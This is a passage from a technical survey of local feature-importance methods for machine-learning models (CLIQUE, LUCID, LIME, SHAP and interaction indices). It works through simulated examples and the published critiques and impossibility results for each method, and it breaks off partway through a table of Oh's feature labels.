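LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, and SHAP both gave importance to features that could not change the outcome. That is leakage if importance is meant to show what could change this prediction, but SHAP values measure something else. Bladen and colleagues write that such scores are not inherently a flaw, that their comparison does not rank the methods in general, and that CLIQUE should complement SHAP and LIME. They also found that LIME does much better here with a smaller neighbourhood than its default.

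ICI did about as badly as LIME in the AND simulation, with an error of 0.418. But Bladen and colleagues say they computed it by shuffling all the features except the one of interest. Casalicchio and colleagues instead define it as shuffling only the feature of interest while holding the others fixed. Under their definition, an irrelevant feature scores zero for the same reason as in CLIQUE, so the poor result is not evidence against local permutation importance.

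A harder simulation had 1,000 cases, 100 features with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and a two-valued switch. The switch determined whether the outcome was three times the sum of the first five features or of the next five. CLIQUE scored v1 higher when the first five were used and v6 higher when the next five were. SHAP values hardly differed between the two settings, and LIME's default version scored both features higher in the same setting.

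We don't know the correct importance scores for real data, but we can compare the scores that different methods give. In a random forest that predicts the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, age and cement content had the highest global importance. Cement's CLIQUE score was 1.68 times as high in samples up to 75 days old as in older ones. For average absolute SHAP values, the ratio was 1.36. For one sample, CLIQUE ranked water clearly first, while the other methods ranked age or cement first.

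In another dataset, the task was to predict where the lichen *Lobaria oregana* grows in the Pacific Northwest. Conifer age had a CLIQUE score near zero at most of the colder sites and mattered more at the warmer ones. Bladen and colleagues explain that the lichen struggles to survive in the cold, so older trees make little difference there. SHAP values also differed between cold and warm sites, though less sharply. But minimum temperature has a correlation of −0.98 with elevation in these data, so the relevant context could equally be elevation.

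Like oscillations, CLIQUE scores depend on how unusual a feature's own value is. In small images of handwritten digits, one pixel was blank in more than 80 percent of 3s and 9s but in fewer than 60 percent of other digits, and its scores were highest for 3s and 9s. If a pixel is dark in eight of the ten digits and blank in the other two, most replacement values are dark. They leave images of the eight digits unchanged but make images of the other two look like something else. So two groups can differ in average score without an interaction.

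### Plausible replacements

All the measures above use marginal replacement, so when features are correlated, they can evaluate the model on cases that never occur. Främling points out that this is harmless if the model's predictions stay within their normal range, as those of tree ensembles typically do. Other models may extrapolate far outside that range. A contextual importance above 1 is a useful warning of this, because no single feature should be able to move the output by more than the output's full permitted range.

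Conditional replacement avoids most implausible cases by drawing only values that fit the rest of the case. This is how Wang and colleagues compute the local score from the previous section, which they call LUCID:

LUCID_j(x) = E[(f(Z, x_−j) − f(x))² | x_−j].

It compares predictions with predictions, so it doesn't need the true outcome.

Suppose x1 is today's temperature and x2 is yesterday's, both standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the model returns x1. This is one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, with the temperature names added to the variables. Given yesterday's temperature, today's has a mean of 0.9·x2 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The LUCID score of x1 is therefore 0.19 + (x1 − 0.9·x2)², while marginal replacement gives 1 + x1².

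| Case (x1, x2) | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Hot day after a hot day (2, 2) | 5 | 0.23 |
| Average day after a warm day (0, 1.2) | 1 | 1.36 |
| Average over all cases | 2 | 0.38 |

Today's temperature matters most when it is extreme under marginal replacement, but when it is surprising given yesterday's temperature under conditional replacement. The model uses today's temperature in the same way in both cases.

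A low conditional score therefore doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which one feature determines another. The determined feature then has a conditional importance of zero, even if it carries all of the predictive signal. If two features are exact copies, both score zero. This score could mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes, because other address fields may already determine the postcode. It is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to measure something it could guess from existing test results.

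Wang and colleagues split their score into two parts:

LUCID_j(x) = Var[f(Z, x_−j)] + (f(x) − E[f(Z, x_−j)])².

The first part, *dispersion*, is how much the prediction varies across plausible replacements. The second, *displacement*, is how far the actual prediction is from the average prediction across those replacements. In the temperature example, the dispersion is 0.19 in every case, so all the differences between cases come from displacement.

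The split also explains the scores in the model that adds 20 for extreme values of x2. A replacement value has a 2 percent chance of being extreme, so the dispersion is 400 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 7.84 in every case. The average contribution of x2 is 0.4, so the displacement is 0.4² = 0.16 in an ordinary case and (20 − 0.4)² = 384.16 in an extreme one. The total scores are 8 and 392. Displacement alone is the local version of LOCO, which is why LOCO gave x2 so little importance in ordinary cases. Averaged over the whole population, dispersion and displacement are always equal.

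### How well can we estimate plausible replacements?

To use LUCID, the analyst has to estimate the distribution of each feature given all the others. Wang and colleagues do this with a Bayesian method that adds up the predictions of many small regression trees. The analyst could instead learn the joint distribution of all the features with a generative random forest, predict the feature from the others and shuffle the prediction errors, or shuffle values only within subgroups of similar cases.

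The five simulations use known prediction functions, so the correct LUCID score of every case is also known. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated scores for x1, averaged over 50 repetitions:

| Simulation | LUCID | Generative forest | Shuffled errors | Subgroups | CLIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, independent features | 0.023 | 0.119 | 0.556 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 4.572 |
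| Spread of x1 depends on x2 | 0.367 | 0.658 | 2.560 | 1.080 | 1.992 |
| Mean of x1 depends on an exclusive-or | 0.509 | 1.286 | 1.599 | 78.090 | 80.327 |
| Extreme values of x2 | 0.087 | 0.206 | 0.881 | 0.051 | 0.254 |

CLIQUE does best in the switch simulation, with less than a twentieth of LUCID's error. The features there are independent, so marginal and conditional replacement are equivalent. LUCID still estimates a dependence between the features, which introduces small errors. The subgroup method also beats LUCID in this simulation and in the one with extreme values.

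CLIQUE's error in the exclusive-or simulation is enormous because it estimates a different quantity from the one the test counts as correct, not because it estimates poorly. The model again returns x1, which varies around 2 if exactly one of x2 and x3 is positive and around −2 otherwise. The correct conditional score averages 2. CLIQUE uses marginal replacement, which often moves x1 from one cluster to the other, so its score averages 10. The subgroup method is meant to estimate the conditional score, but it forms groups by splitting the data on one feature at a time. Neither x2 nor x3 carries any signal alone, so its score ends up close to that of marginal replacement.

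The third simulation is the earlier example in which the local scores are wrong but their average is right. Wang and colleagues prove that any method that uses one replacement distribution for all cases has a mean squared error of at least 2 in this simulation, however much data it has. Their method has an error of 0.37, so it only partly solves the problem.

Irrelevant features also make estimation harder. When Wang and colleagues added up to 20 features of pure noise, the error of the generative forest rose sharply, while their own Bayesian method was far more stable. Their method also provides an interval for each score. Its 90 percent intervals contained the correct score about 92 percent of the time in the correlated simulation and 98 percent in the switch simulation. The method requires fitting a computationally demanding model for every feature, but the fitted models can then score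 any number of cases.

### When no single change makes a difference

Better replacement values can't help if no value of the feature would change the prediction. Under the earlier OR rule, an applicant with both a steady income and a guarantor would still get the loan after losing either one. Both features therefore get zero oscillation, contextual importance, local permutation importance, CLIQUE and LUCID scores. Taken literally, these scores mean that nothing about the applicant mattered, although the two features together decided the outcome.

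The product model has the same problem at (0, 0), where raising either feature alone does not change the prediction. These zero effects are correct for single changes, but they are a poor summary of why the model made its prediction.

One remedy is to vary several features at once. Contextual importance and local permutation importance are both defined for groups of features, and *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* notes that its score extends easily to two or more features. If half of all applicants have a steady income and, independently, half have a guarantor, replacing both features turns the approval into a refusal a quarter of the time. The group has an oscillation of 0.25, and its contextual importance is 1 because these two features can produce either outcome. At (0, 0) in the product model, the group also has an oscillation of 0.25.

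Group scores also help when features share information. If two features are exact copies, each has a LUCID score of zero, but the pair gets full credit when their replacement values can change together. The weather features in the bicycle data were a milder example.

The analyst still has to find the right group of features to change. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and pairs may not be enough. If a third condition, such as owning a house, would also secure the loan, an applicant who meets all three has a score of zero for each feature alone and for each pair, because the decision can change only if all three are replaced.

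Oh reduces the search with a screening step that compares each feature's in-context effect with its standalone effect. This applicant's income makes no difference, but it would for someone without a guarantor, so the two effects differ and income stays in the search. The screening also works for the applicant with three spare conditions, because it treats all the other features as one block. Oh then tests pairs among the 12 features with the largest differences. For that applicant, the pair tests would find nothing, because replacing any two of the conditions leaves the third in place.

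Sensible groups often come from knowledge of the subject. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* combines the Titanic features into groups such as family and wealth. But a group score doesn't show how the features inside the group combine. An OR rule with both conditions met and an AND rule with neither met have the same group oscillation, 0.25, even though the applicant needs only one condition under the OR rule and both under the AND rule.

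The scores also don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. At (1, 1) in the product model, each feature has an oscillation of 0.5, for a total of 1, but the prediction is only 0.75 above the average. For the applicant with an income and a guarantor, the scores add up to 0, but the prediction is 0.25 above the average. So neither an oscillation nor a CLIQUE score is the percentage of a prediction that a feature accounts for.

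Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, deal with redundant features by perturbing every subset of features instead of one feature at a time. The Shapley value splits the loan applicant's 0.25 into 0.125 for income and 0.125 for the guarantor. The scores add up to 0.25 and neither is zero, but each feature gets credit for a decision it could not have changed alone.

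## Do SHAP and LIME show what matters in a particular case?

SHAP and LIME are the two best-known methods for explaining single predictions. Unlike most of the measures in the previous section, they change several features at once. They can therefore give scores to features that make a difference only together, but they can also give a sizeable score to a feature when no change to it would alter the prediction. Researchers disagree about whether such scores are errors or correct answers to a different question.

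### The SHAP calculation

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, build SHAP values from a series of average predictions. To compute one of these averages, choose a set of features, called a coalition, that keep the case's values. Draw the other features from the reference distribution and average the model's predictions. For the case (0, 1) in the product model on [0,1], there are four coalitions:

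| Features that keep their values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| x1 = 0 | 0 |
| x2 = 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 0 |

Now start with no features and add them one at a time. If x1 comes first, the average falls from 1/4 to 0, and adding x2 changes nothing. If x2 comes first, the average rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and adding x1 lowers it to 0. A feature's SHAP value is the change it makes, averaged over all possible orders:

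x1: (−1/4 − 1/2)/2 = −3/8

x2: (1/4 + 0)/2 = +1/8

The two values add up to −1/4, which is the prediction of 0 minus the average of 1/4. But x2 gets 1/8 even though changing it here would not affect the prediction. In the online shop, this is a day with no visitors, and the excellent conversion rate still gets a positive SHAP value, as if it had raised sales.

When x2 comes first, its change is the standalone effect of 0.25, and when it comes last, its change is the in-context effect of 0. With two features, the SHAP value is the average of these two effects. With more features, each effect's weight is one divided by the number of features, so in a model with ten features the in-context effect has a weight of only a tenth. The remaining weight goes to coalitions that contain some but not all of the other features.

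### Leakage from the unused branch

In the switch model's case (0.8, −0.6, 0.5), x3 is positive, so the prediction is x1 and x2 is inactive, meaning that changing x2 has no effect.

x2's contribution to a coalition depends only on whether the coalition already includes x3. Without x3, half of the replacement cases use the other branch, so setting x2 to −0.6 lowers the average prediction by 0.3. With x3, the model never uses that branch, so x2 has no effect. Since x2 comes before x3 in half of all orders, its SHAP value is −0.15, a quarter of x2's actual value of −0.6.

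The active feature, x1, raises the average prediction by 0.4 if it comes before x3 and by the full 0.8 if it comes after. Its SHAP value is the mean of the two, 0.6, which is three quarters of x1's value of 0.8. The switch gets 0.35 and the inactive feature gets −0.15, so the three SHAP values add up to 0.8.

SHAP can even rank an inactive feature above the active one. For the case (0.2, −0.9, 0.5), the SHAP values are 0.15 for x1, −0.225 for x2 and 0.275 for x3, so x1 ranks last by absolute value, although it is the only feature in the active formula. The inactive feature outranks the active one whenever the absolute value of the inactive feature is more than three times that of the active feature, which happens in one case in six.

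Leakage is worst for cases in unusual contexts. Suppose x3 is positive in only 10 percent of the population. In that minority, x1 receives an attribution equal to 55 percent of its own value, and the inactive x2 receives 45 percent of its own. In the majority, the active feature receives 95 percent of its value and the inactive one 5 percent. So a patient with a rare condition is more likely to get an explanation that mixes in the rule that applies to everyone else.

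Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that a sound local method should give no importance to a feature that neither influences the output nor is statistically related to features that do. They prove that SHAP violates this principle in piecewise linear models. These models, which include the switch model, divide the input space into boxes and apply a separate linear formula in each. The proof assumes independent features and exact calculation, so neither correlation nor sampling error can explain the violation.

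In their theorem, a feature's SHAP value is a sum with one term for each box, including boxes that do not contain the case. The value can therefore depend on formulas that the model did not use for this prediction. A feature with a coefficient of zero in the case's own box can still get a nonzero score if its coefficient is nonzero in another box.

By the formula, if a feature has no role in drawing the boundaries, another box affects its score only through coalitions that omit every feature keeping the case out of that box. In the switch model, these are the coalitions without x3. A feature that the model never uses still gets a score of zero. Amoukou and Brunel also question averaging over all coalitions, since some coalitions predict poorly and may add noise to the scores. Their alternative, R-LOCO, computes importance within groups of cases that have similar importance scores.

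### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how LIME fits a simple model around a case. LIME generates altered versions of the case and obtains the original model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to versions that are similar to the original case. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

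LIME weights each version z of the case x by exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small σ restricts the fit to versions close to x, while a large σ gives distant versions almost as much weight as near ones.

A linear fit can't represent two different rules, so if the neighbourhood crosses a boundary between contexts, the fit blends them. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prediction is 2·x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. At x2 = 2, the slope for x2 is 8 on the positive side and −4 on the other. The fitted slope is roughly the weighted average of the two. If more than a third of the weight lies on the positive side, a case on the negative side gets a positive coefficient for x2, although raising x2 would lower its prediction. The paper reports such misleading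 coefficients for x1 between −0.4 and 0.

At exactly one third, the two slopes cancel and x2 appears irrelevant on both sides. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyzes a version of LIME theoretically and shows that coefficients can also vanish at certain kernel widths. A near-zero coefficient may therefore result from the choice of width, and repeating the fit with other widths is a simple check.

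For tabular data, the standard software adds a binning step that makes LIME less local than its name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the software divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, with equal numbers of training cases. To generate a new case, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value within it, so the samples cover the whole range of the data. The linear model's only inputs are whether each feature is in the same bin as in the original case, and the distance between a new case and the original depends only on how many features are in different bins.

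This makes LIME easy to work out for the switch model. Each feature in a different bin multiplies a sample's weight by the same factor, which depends on the kernel width. With many samples and no penalty on the coefficients, a feature's coefficient is the weighted average prediction when the feature is in the case's bin, minus the weighted average when it is not. For the case (0.8, −0.6, 0.5), this gives:

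| Explanation | x1 (active) | x2 (inactive) | x3 (switch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, factor 0.75 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 0.08 |
| LIME, factor 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.69 |
| LIME, factor 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| SHAP | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.35 |

With three features, a factor of 0.75 is close to the software's default. At this setting, LIME hardly distinguishes the active feature from the inactive one and almost misses the switch. A narrower kernel solves both problems here, which agrees with Bladen and colleagues' earlier finding that LIME leaked much less with a smaller neighbourhood.

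But a narrow kernel needs many more samples. With ten features and four bins each, only about one sample in 34,000 matches the case's bin on at least nine features. A few thousand samples would leave almost nothing to fit, and the coefficients would change from one run to the next.

Even a very narrow kernel cannot help if a boundary falls inside a bin. Suppose the model switches at x3 = 0.25 instead of 0, and the case has x3 = 0.3. Its bin runs from 0 to 0.5, so half of the samples in that bin fall on the wrong side of the switch. The coefficients are then 0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. Garreau and von Luxburg report misleading artefacts when they apply LIME to decision trees, whose predictions change at thresholds like this one.

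They also show that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features the model never uses get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well LIME's linear model fits the samples and showing this to the user. A poor fit is a sign that the neighbourhood may contain more than one context.

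Ghalebikesabi and colleagues apply the idea of a neighbourhood to SHAP in a method called Neighbourhood SHAP. It gives more weight to replacement values close to the case, so the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a local average. In the switch model, an inactive feature gets a score near zero if few of the replacements cross the boundary. The analyst again has to choose a width. A very large width reproduces ordinary SHAP, and a very small width reduces every score to zero because the prediction hardly differs from those of its closest neighbours. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of widths and using them alongside ordinary SHAP values.

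### Is leakage an error?

SHAP values explain why a prediction differs from the average, and the average includes cases from every context. In the switch model, someone who knew only that x2 is −0.6 should expect a prediction of −0.3 instead of 0. The SHAP value of x2 includes this change because SHAP averages over every order in which one could learn the features. A nonzero SHAP value for x2 therefore doesn't mean that changing x2 would change the prediction for this case.

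The scores change if we compare the case with a different set of cases. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that users should choose the reference distribution to match the comparison they want. If we compare (0.8, −0.6, 0.5) only with cases where x3 is positive, x1 gets the full 0.8 and x2 gets 0. But x3 also gets 0, because it is positive in all of those cases. This is a good explanation for someone who takes the context for granted, but it doesn't show why the context matters.

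Requiring a score of zero for every inactive feature also has a drawback. For the loan applicant with both a steady income and a guarantor, no method can give both features zero and still account for the gap of 1/4 between the prediction and the average. SHAP scores must add up to that gap, so each feature got 1/8. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) likewise reports that simple attempts to require zero scores for locally irrelevant features lead to contradictions.

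Many people would find 1/8 each a sensible answer for this applicant. But the same arithmetic gives x2 1/8 at (0, 1) in the product model, where it looks like a mistake. In Oh's terms, the applicant's income is redundant and x2 is gated, but they have the same standalone and in-context effects, so any formula that uses only those two effects must treat them alike.

Lundberg and Lee defend SHAP with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that give each feature one number, only Shapley values satisfy three requirements. The numbers and the average prediction must add up to the model's prediction for the case. Features missing from the case must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition of other features, its number must not fall.

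In the uniqueness theorem, "missing" features are those absent from the input, not those that are inactive, so the theorem does not prevent leakage. It also takes the average prediction for each coalition as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem does not specify how to compute those averages, although this choice affects the scores. The theorem therefore does not determine whether to compare a patient with all patients or only with those who have the same condition.

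*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a study of human intuition that gives SHAP some support. In it, 33 people in the United States explained the output of small models that computed a "sickness score" from symptoms such as fever and cough. The models were an AND rule, an OR rule, an exclusive-or and a sum, and each participant explained three cases per model. People divided the credit among the symptoms in a way that matched Shapley values. This is a reason to use SHAP for dividing credit, but the study did not test whether the scores helped people predict what would happen if a symptom changed.

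A third criterion, from logic, counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to some set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were removed. For the loan applicant, income and guarantor are both relevant because either alone guarantees approval. At (0, 1) in the product model, x1 = 0 guarantees the prediction by itself, so x2 is irrelevant. This criterion therefore distinguishes two cases that SHAP treats alike.

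*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones, sometimes in the same case. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens partly because the calculation includes coalitions that should not count. In the switch model, the coalitions without x3 should not count if the goal is to find what determined this prediction, but there is no obvious reason to exclude them if the goal is to explain why the prediction differs from the population average.

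### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that Shapley values can be uninformative or misleading when people read them as importance, though it does not prove that good explanations are impossible. For example, if a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, all the features get the same score, f(x)/d, even when their values differ.

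For the product model on [−1,1], the prediction at (0.1, 0.9) is 0.09. SHAP gives each feature 0.045, because all of the prediction comes from the interaction and SHAP divides that equally. But changing x1 alone can move the prediction to any value from −0.9 to 0.9, whereas changing x2 alone can move it only to values from −0.1 to 0.1. An interaction index would assign the 0.09 to the pair, but that wouldn't show which feature can change the prediction more either.

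The sign of a SHAP value is an equally poor guide to action. In another of their examples, the model is 2 − (x − 1)² and x has a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the prediction is 2 and the average is 0, so x has a SHAP value of +2. Raising x further would lower the prediction, which is highest at x = 1, though someone might take the positive SHAP value to mean the opposite. Kumar and colleagues also object that the average prediction may be a strange point of comparison, since there may be no case with that prediction.

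In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn the last kind of failure into a general theorem about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is *linear* if each feature in an additive model gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

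Suppose you want to use a feature's score to decide which of two ways the prediction responds to small changes in that feature, such as whether it rises or falls. According to the theorem, no decision rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to identify at least 80 percent of the models of one kind, it cannot be guaranteed to identify more than 20 percent of the other kind.

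Even in a model with one feature, the SHAP value may not show how the prediction responds to small changes in that feature. The SHAP value must equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and its score rises with income near the applicant's own income. Changing the model's predictions for people with very different incomes can raise or lower the average, and so make the applicant's SHAP value negative, zero or positive, without changing that local rise. This problem does not require an interaction, whereas the leakage in the switch model does. Both arise because SHAP values depend on predictions far from the case being explained.

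The theorem assumes that the reference distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave differently there. Neural networks usually meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for them SHAP values do show the direction of an effect. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that SHAP is wrong about most models that people train.

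Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods in practice by training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per network, they checked whether one could tell from the scores if raising a feature was better than lowering it, and if the prediction was sensitive to small changes in the feature. The changes were up to 10 percent of the feature's range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

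The results show that people should not use SHAP to advise an applicant which way to change a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly at nearby values instead. Because the results are about local changes, they do not show that SHAP fails to explain the gap between a prediction and the average prediction.

Testing an effect by evaluating the model directly takes far more evaluations when many features can change than when only one can. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. By their formula, five random evaluations are enough to detect such an effect at least 90 percent of the time. For ten features that can change together, they estimate that about 20,000 are needed. A ceteris-paribus profile evaluates the model directly while changing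 only one feature, which is why it shows the direction of an effect so reliably.

Later papers have extended the negative results to other situations. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups can. It also argues that the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues relies on complex functions and offers no clear way forward. The second criticism seems too strong, since anyone with a specific question can use direct evaluation.

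Correlated features also cause problems separate from leakage. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives an example in which all the data lie on a ring and one feature's SHAP value is zero at every point, although the model's output depends on that feature. Marginal replacement creates cases outside the ring, and the model's predictions there were chosen so that the contributions cancel. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. This impossibility arises because equally good models can rely on different features, whereas leakage can occur in a single model with independent features.

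Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose giving up completeness. They choose scores for simple models that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then add these scores to obtain scores for more complex models. Giving up completeness alone does not remove leakage. In the simplest version of their method, a feature's score is the average prediction when that feature keeps its value. At (0, 1) in the product model, x1 then scores 0 and x2 scores 1/2, although x1 is the only feature that could change the prediction.

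## Can an explanation show how features act together?

A SHAP value mixes what a feature does alone with what it does in combination with other features. Several measures report the combined effect separately, but most show only which features interact and how strongly, not whether one feature strengthens another, replaces it or switches it off.

### Measuring the interaction of a pair

The H-statistic, which Oh credits to Friedman and Popescu (2008), gives a pair of features one global score. Their joint partial dependence is the average prediction for each combination of their values, and the score is the share of its variance that the two single-feature partial dependence curves can't explain. In the product model, the score is 1/7 when the features range from 0 to 1, and 1 when they range from −1 to 1. In the switch model, where x3 determines whether the prediction equals x1 or x2, the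 score is 1/2 for x3 paired with either x1 or x2, and 0 for x1 and x2.

These scores correctly show that x3 interacts with both of the others, but they don't show in which cases x1 matters. They can also be unreliable for fitted models. Oh computed them for models fitted to functions with known interactions, then checked as many top-ranked pairs as there were true interactions. All of those pairs were correct for random forests, compared with 54 percent for boosted trees and 15 percent for neural networks. A likely reason is that the statistic is a ratio, so two features with almost no effect can score highly if the little effect they have comes from an interaction the model learned by accident.

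Measures for single cases start from the second difference, which compares the effect of one feature with and without another. Let v(T) be the average prediction when the features in coalition T keep the case's values. The interaction of features i and j in the presence of T is

Δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all coalitions of the other features:

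SII_ij = Σ_T [|T|!·(n − |T| − 2)!/(n − 1)!]·Δ_ij(T),

where n is the number of features. The weights give every coalition size the same total influence.

SHAP interaction values use this index to take a SHAP value apart. Half of each pair value belongs to each of its two features, and what remains of the SHAP value is the feature's main effect. For tree ensembles, software can compute the values exactly. Here they are for the switch model's case (0.8, −0.6, 0.5), in which x3 is positive and the prediction is x1:

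| Feature | Main effect | Pair values | SHAP value | In-context effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (active) | 0.4 | 0.4 with x3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| x2 (inactive) | −0.3 | 0.3 with x3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| x3 (switch) | 0 | 0.4 with x1, 0.3 with x2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The table shows how the leakage to x2 arises. The main effect of x2 is −0.3 and its interaction with x3 cancels this completely, but SHAP assigns only half of the cancellation to x2. If no interaction involves more than two features, a feature's in-context effect is its main effect plus the whole of each pair value that involves it. Someone who sees the separate terms can therefore work out that x2 is inactive, which they couldn't tell from the SHAP value alone.

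Splitting a pair's interaction value equally between its two features is a convention. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) propose dividing it according to how the interaction builds up as the features move from a baseline case to another case. If x1 and x2 both move from 0 to 1, the function x1²·x2 rises by 1, all of it through interaction. Equal splitting gives each feature 1/2, but their method approaches 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2 as the features move in smaller steps. On a dataset of German loan applicants, the method changed the ranking of features in 12.3 percent of cases.

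### Larger groups of features

A triple's interaction is the amount by which the second difference of two features changes when the third joins. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general formula for a set S of s features:

Δ_S(T) = Σ_L (−1)^(s − |L|)·v(T ∪ L),

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S. A pair needs four average predictions per coalition, a triple eight, and a set of s features 2^s.

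The number of scores grows too, since ten features have 45 pairs but 120 triples. Estimates also become noisier. Thies and colleagues show that, for a common sampling method, the bound on the variance for a set of s features grows with n to the power s − 1, where n is the total number of features. With 100 features, moving from pairs to triples makes that bound 100 times larger for the same number of sampled coalitions.

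Analysts therefore usually consider only interactions of up to some number of features, k. The index k-SII divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among single features and these interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) showed that indices of this kind recover a model's terms if the model contains no larger interactions. If it does contain larger ones, an index must either assign their effects to the smaller terms or leave them out.

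### One pair value, two opposite rules

A negative pair value means that two features together add less than the sum of their separate effects. Consider again the two banks, one of which requires an income and a clean credit record while the other accepts either an income or a guarantor. Each condition holds for half of all applicants. Oh's calculation for an applicant who meets both conditions of the OR rule is

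1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25,

and for an applicant with an income but a poor credit record under the AND rule it is

0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

So the pair value, like income's SHAP value, is the same whether the income is redundant or gated. A loan adviser couldn't use the −0.25 to work out which situation an applicant is in, however precisely it was estimated.

The other feature's main effect does differ, at +0.25 for the guarantor and −0.25 for the poor credit record. The full set of scores therefore distinguishes the two cases, but a reader who looks only at income and its interaction will miss the difference.

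### An effect that needs three features

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves that pair values can also misrepresent an interaction among three features. Its example is the exclusive-or of three independent coin flips, where the output is 1 if an odd number of flips are 1. The expected output is still 1/2 if you know only one or two of the flips, and it changes only when you know all three.

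For a pair of flips, the second difference is therefore 0 when the third is unknown. When the third is known, it is the output minus 1/2, either +1/2 or −1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages these two cases and gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4, although no pair has any effect without the third flip. Other indices, such as Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP, separate interactions of different sizes and give every pair 0, so the effect does not appear in a report that shows only pairs.

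The zeros depend on computing those indices up to triples. If the analyst stops at pairs, the Shapley–Taylor index divides the triple's effect among the pairs and gives each one +1/6 or −1/6. An analyst who computes and reports triples will see the full effect of 1/2. The theorem is a strong argument against summarizing a model by its pairwise interactions, but a weaker one against interaction scores in general. Aghilar and colleagues write that it is not a universal impossibility result.

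They propose three numbers per feature in place of one per pair. Each is based on how much the model's error falls when the feature joins a coalition:

- **Uniqueness** is the smallest reduction in any coalition.
- **Redundancy** is the reduction when the feature joins first, minus the smallest.
- **Synergy** is the largest reduction minus the reduction when the feature joins first.

In the three-way exclusive-or, a flip reduces the expected squared error by 1/2 if it comes last and does not reduce it otherwise. The flip's uniqueness and redundancy are 0, and its synergy is 1/2.

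These numbers also distinguish the two loan applicants. Under the OR rule, income has a redundancy of 0.25 and no synergy. Under the AND rule, it has a uniqueness of −0.25, no redundancy and a synergy of 0.25. This synergy is hard to interpret, though, because income contributes nothing to the refusal. Income alone wrongly raises the predicted chance of approval, and the synergy reflects only the credit record correcting that error.

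### Six labels for how a feature acts

Oh's method, localized case-based feature importance, replaces such numbers with a word. It compares the case with background cases drawn from the training data. For each feature and each background case, it obtains predictions for four inputs:

| Input | Feature comes from | All other features come from |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | the case | the case |
| Case without the feature | the background | the case |
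| Feature alone | the case | the background |
| Background | the background | the background |

The first prediction minus the second gives the in-context effect, B. The third minus the fourth gives the standalone effect, A, and the second minus the fourth gives the effect of the remaining features, C. The method averages all three over the background cases and computes the interaction effect as D = B − A, which is zero if the feature enters the model additively.

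Two thresholds determine which differences count. The smallest relevant effect, τ, is by default a tenth of the standard deviation of the predictions. The relative threshold κ is 0.1. The method goes through the rules in this order and assigns the first label that fits:

| Label | Rule (sizes ignore the sign) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both at most τ in size | a feature the model never uses |
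| Standalone | D is at most τ in size, or at most κ times the larger of A and B | x1 in a sum |
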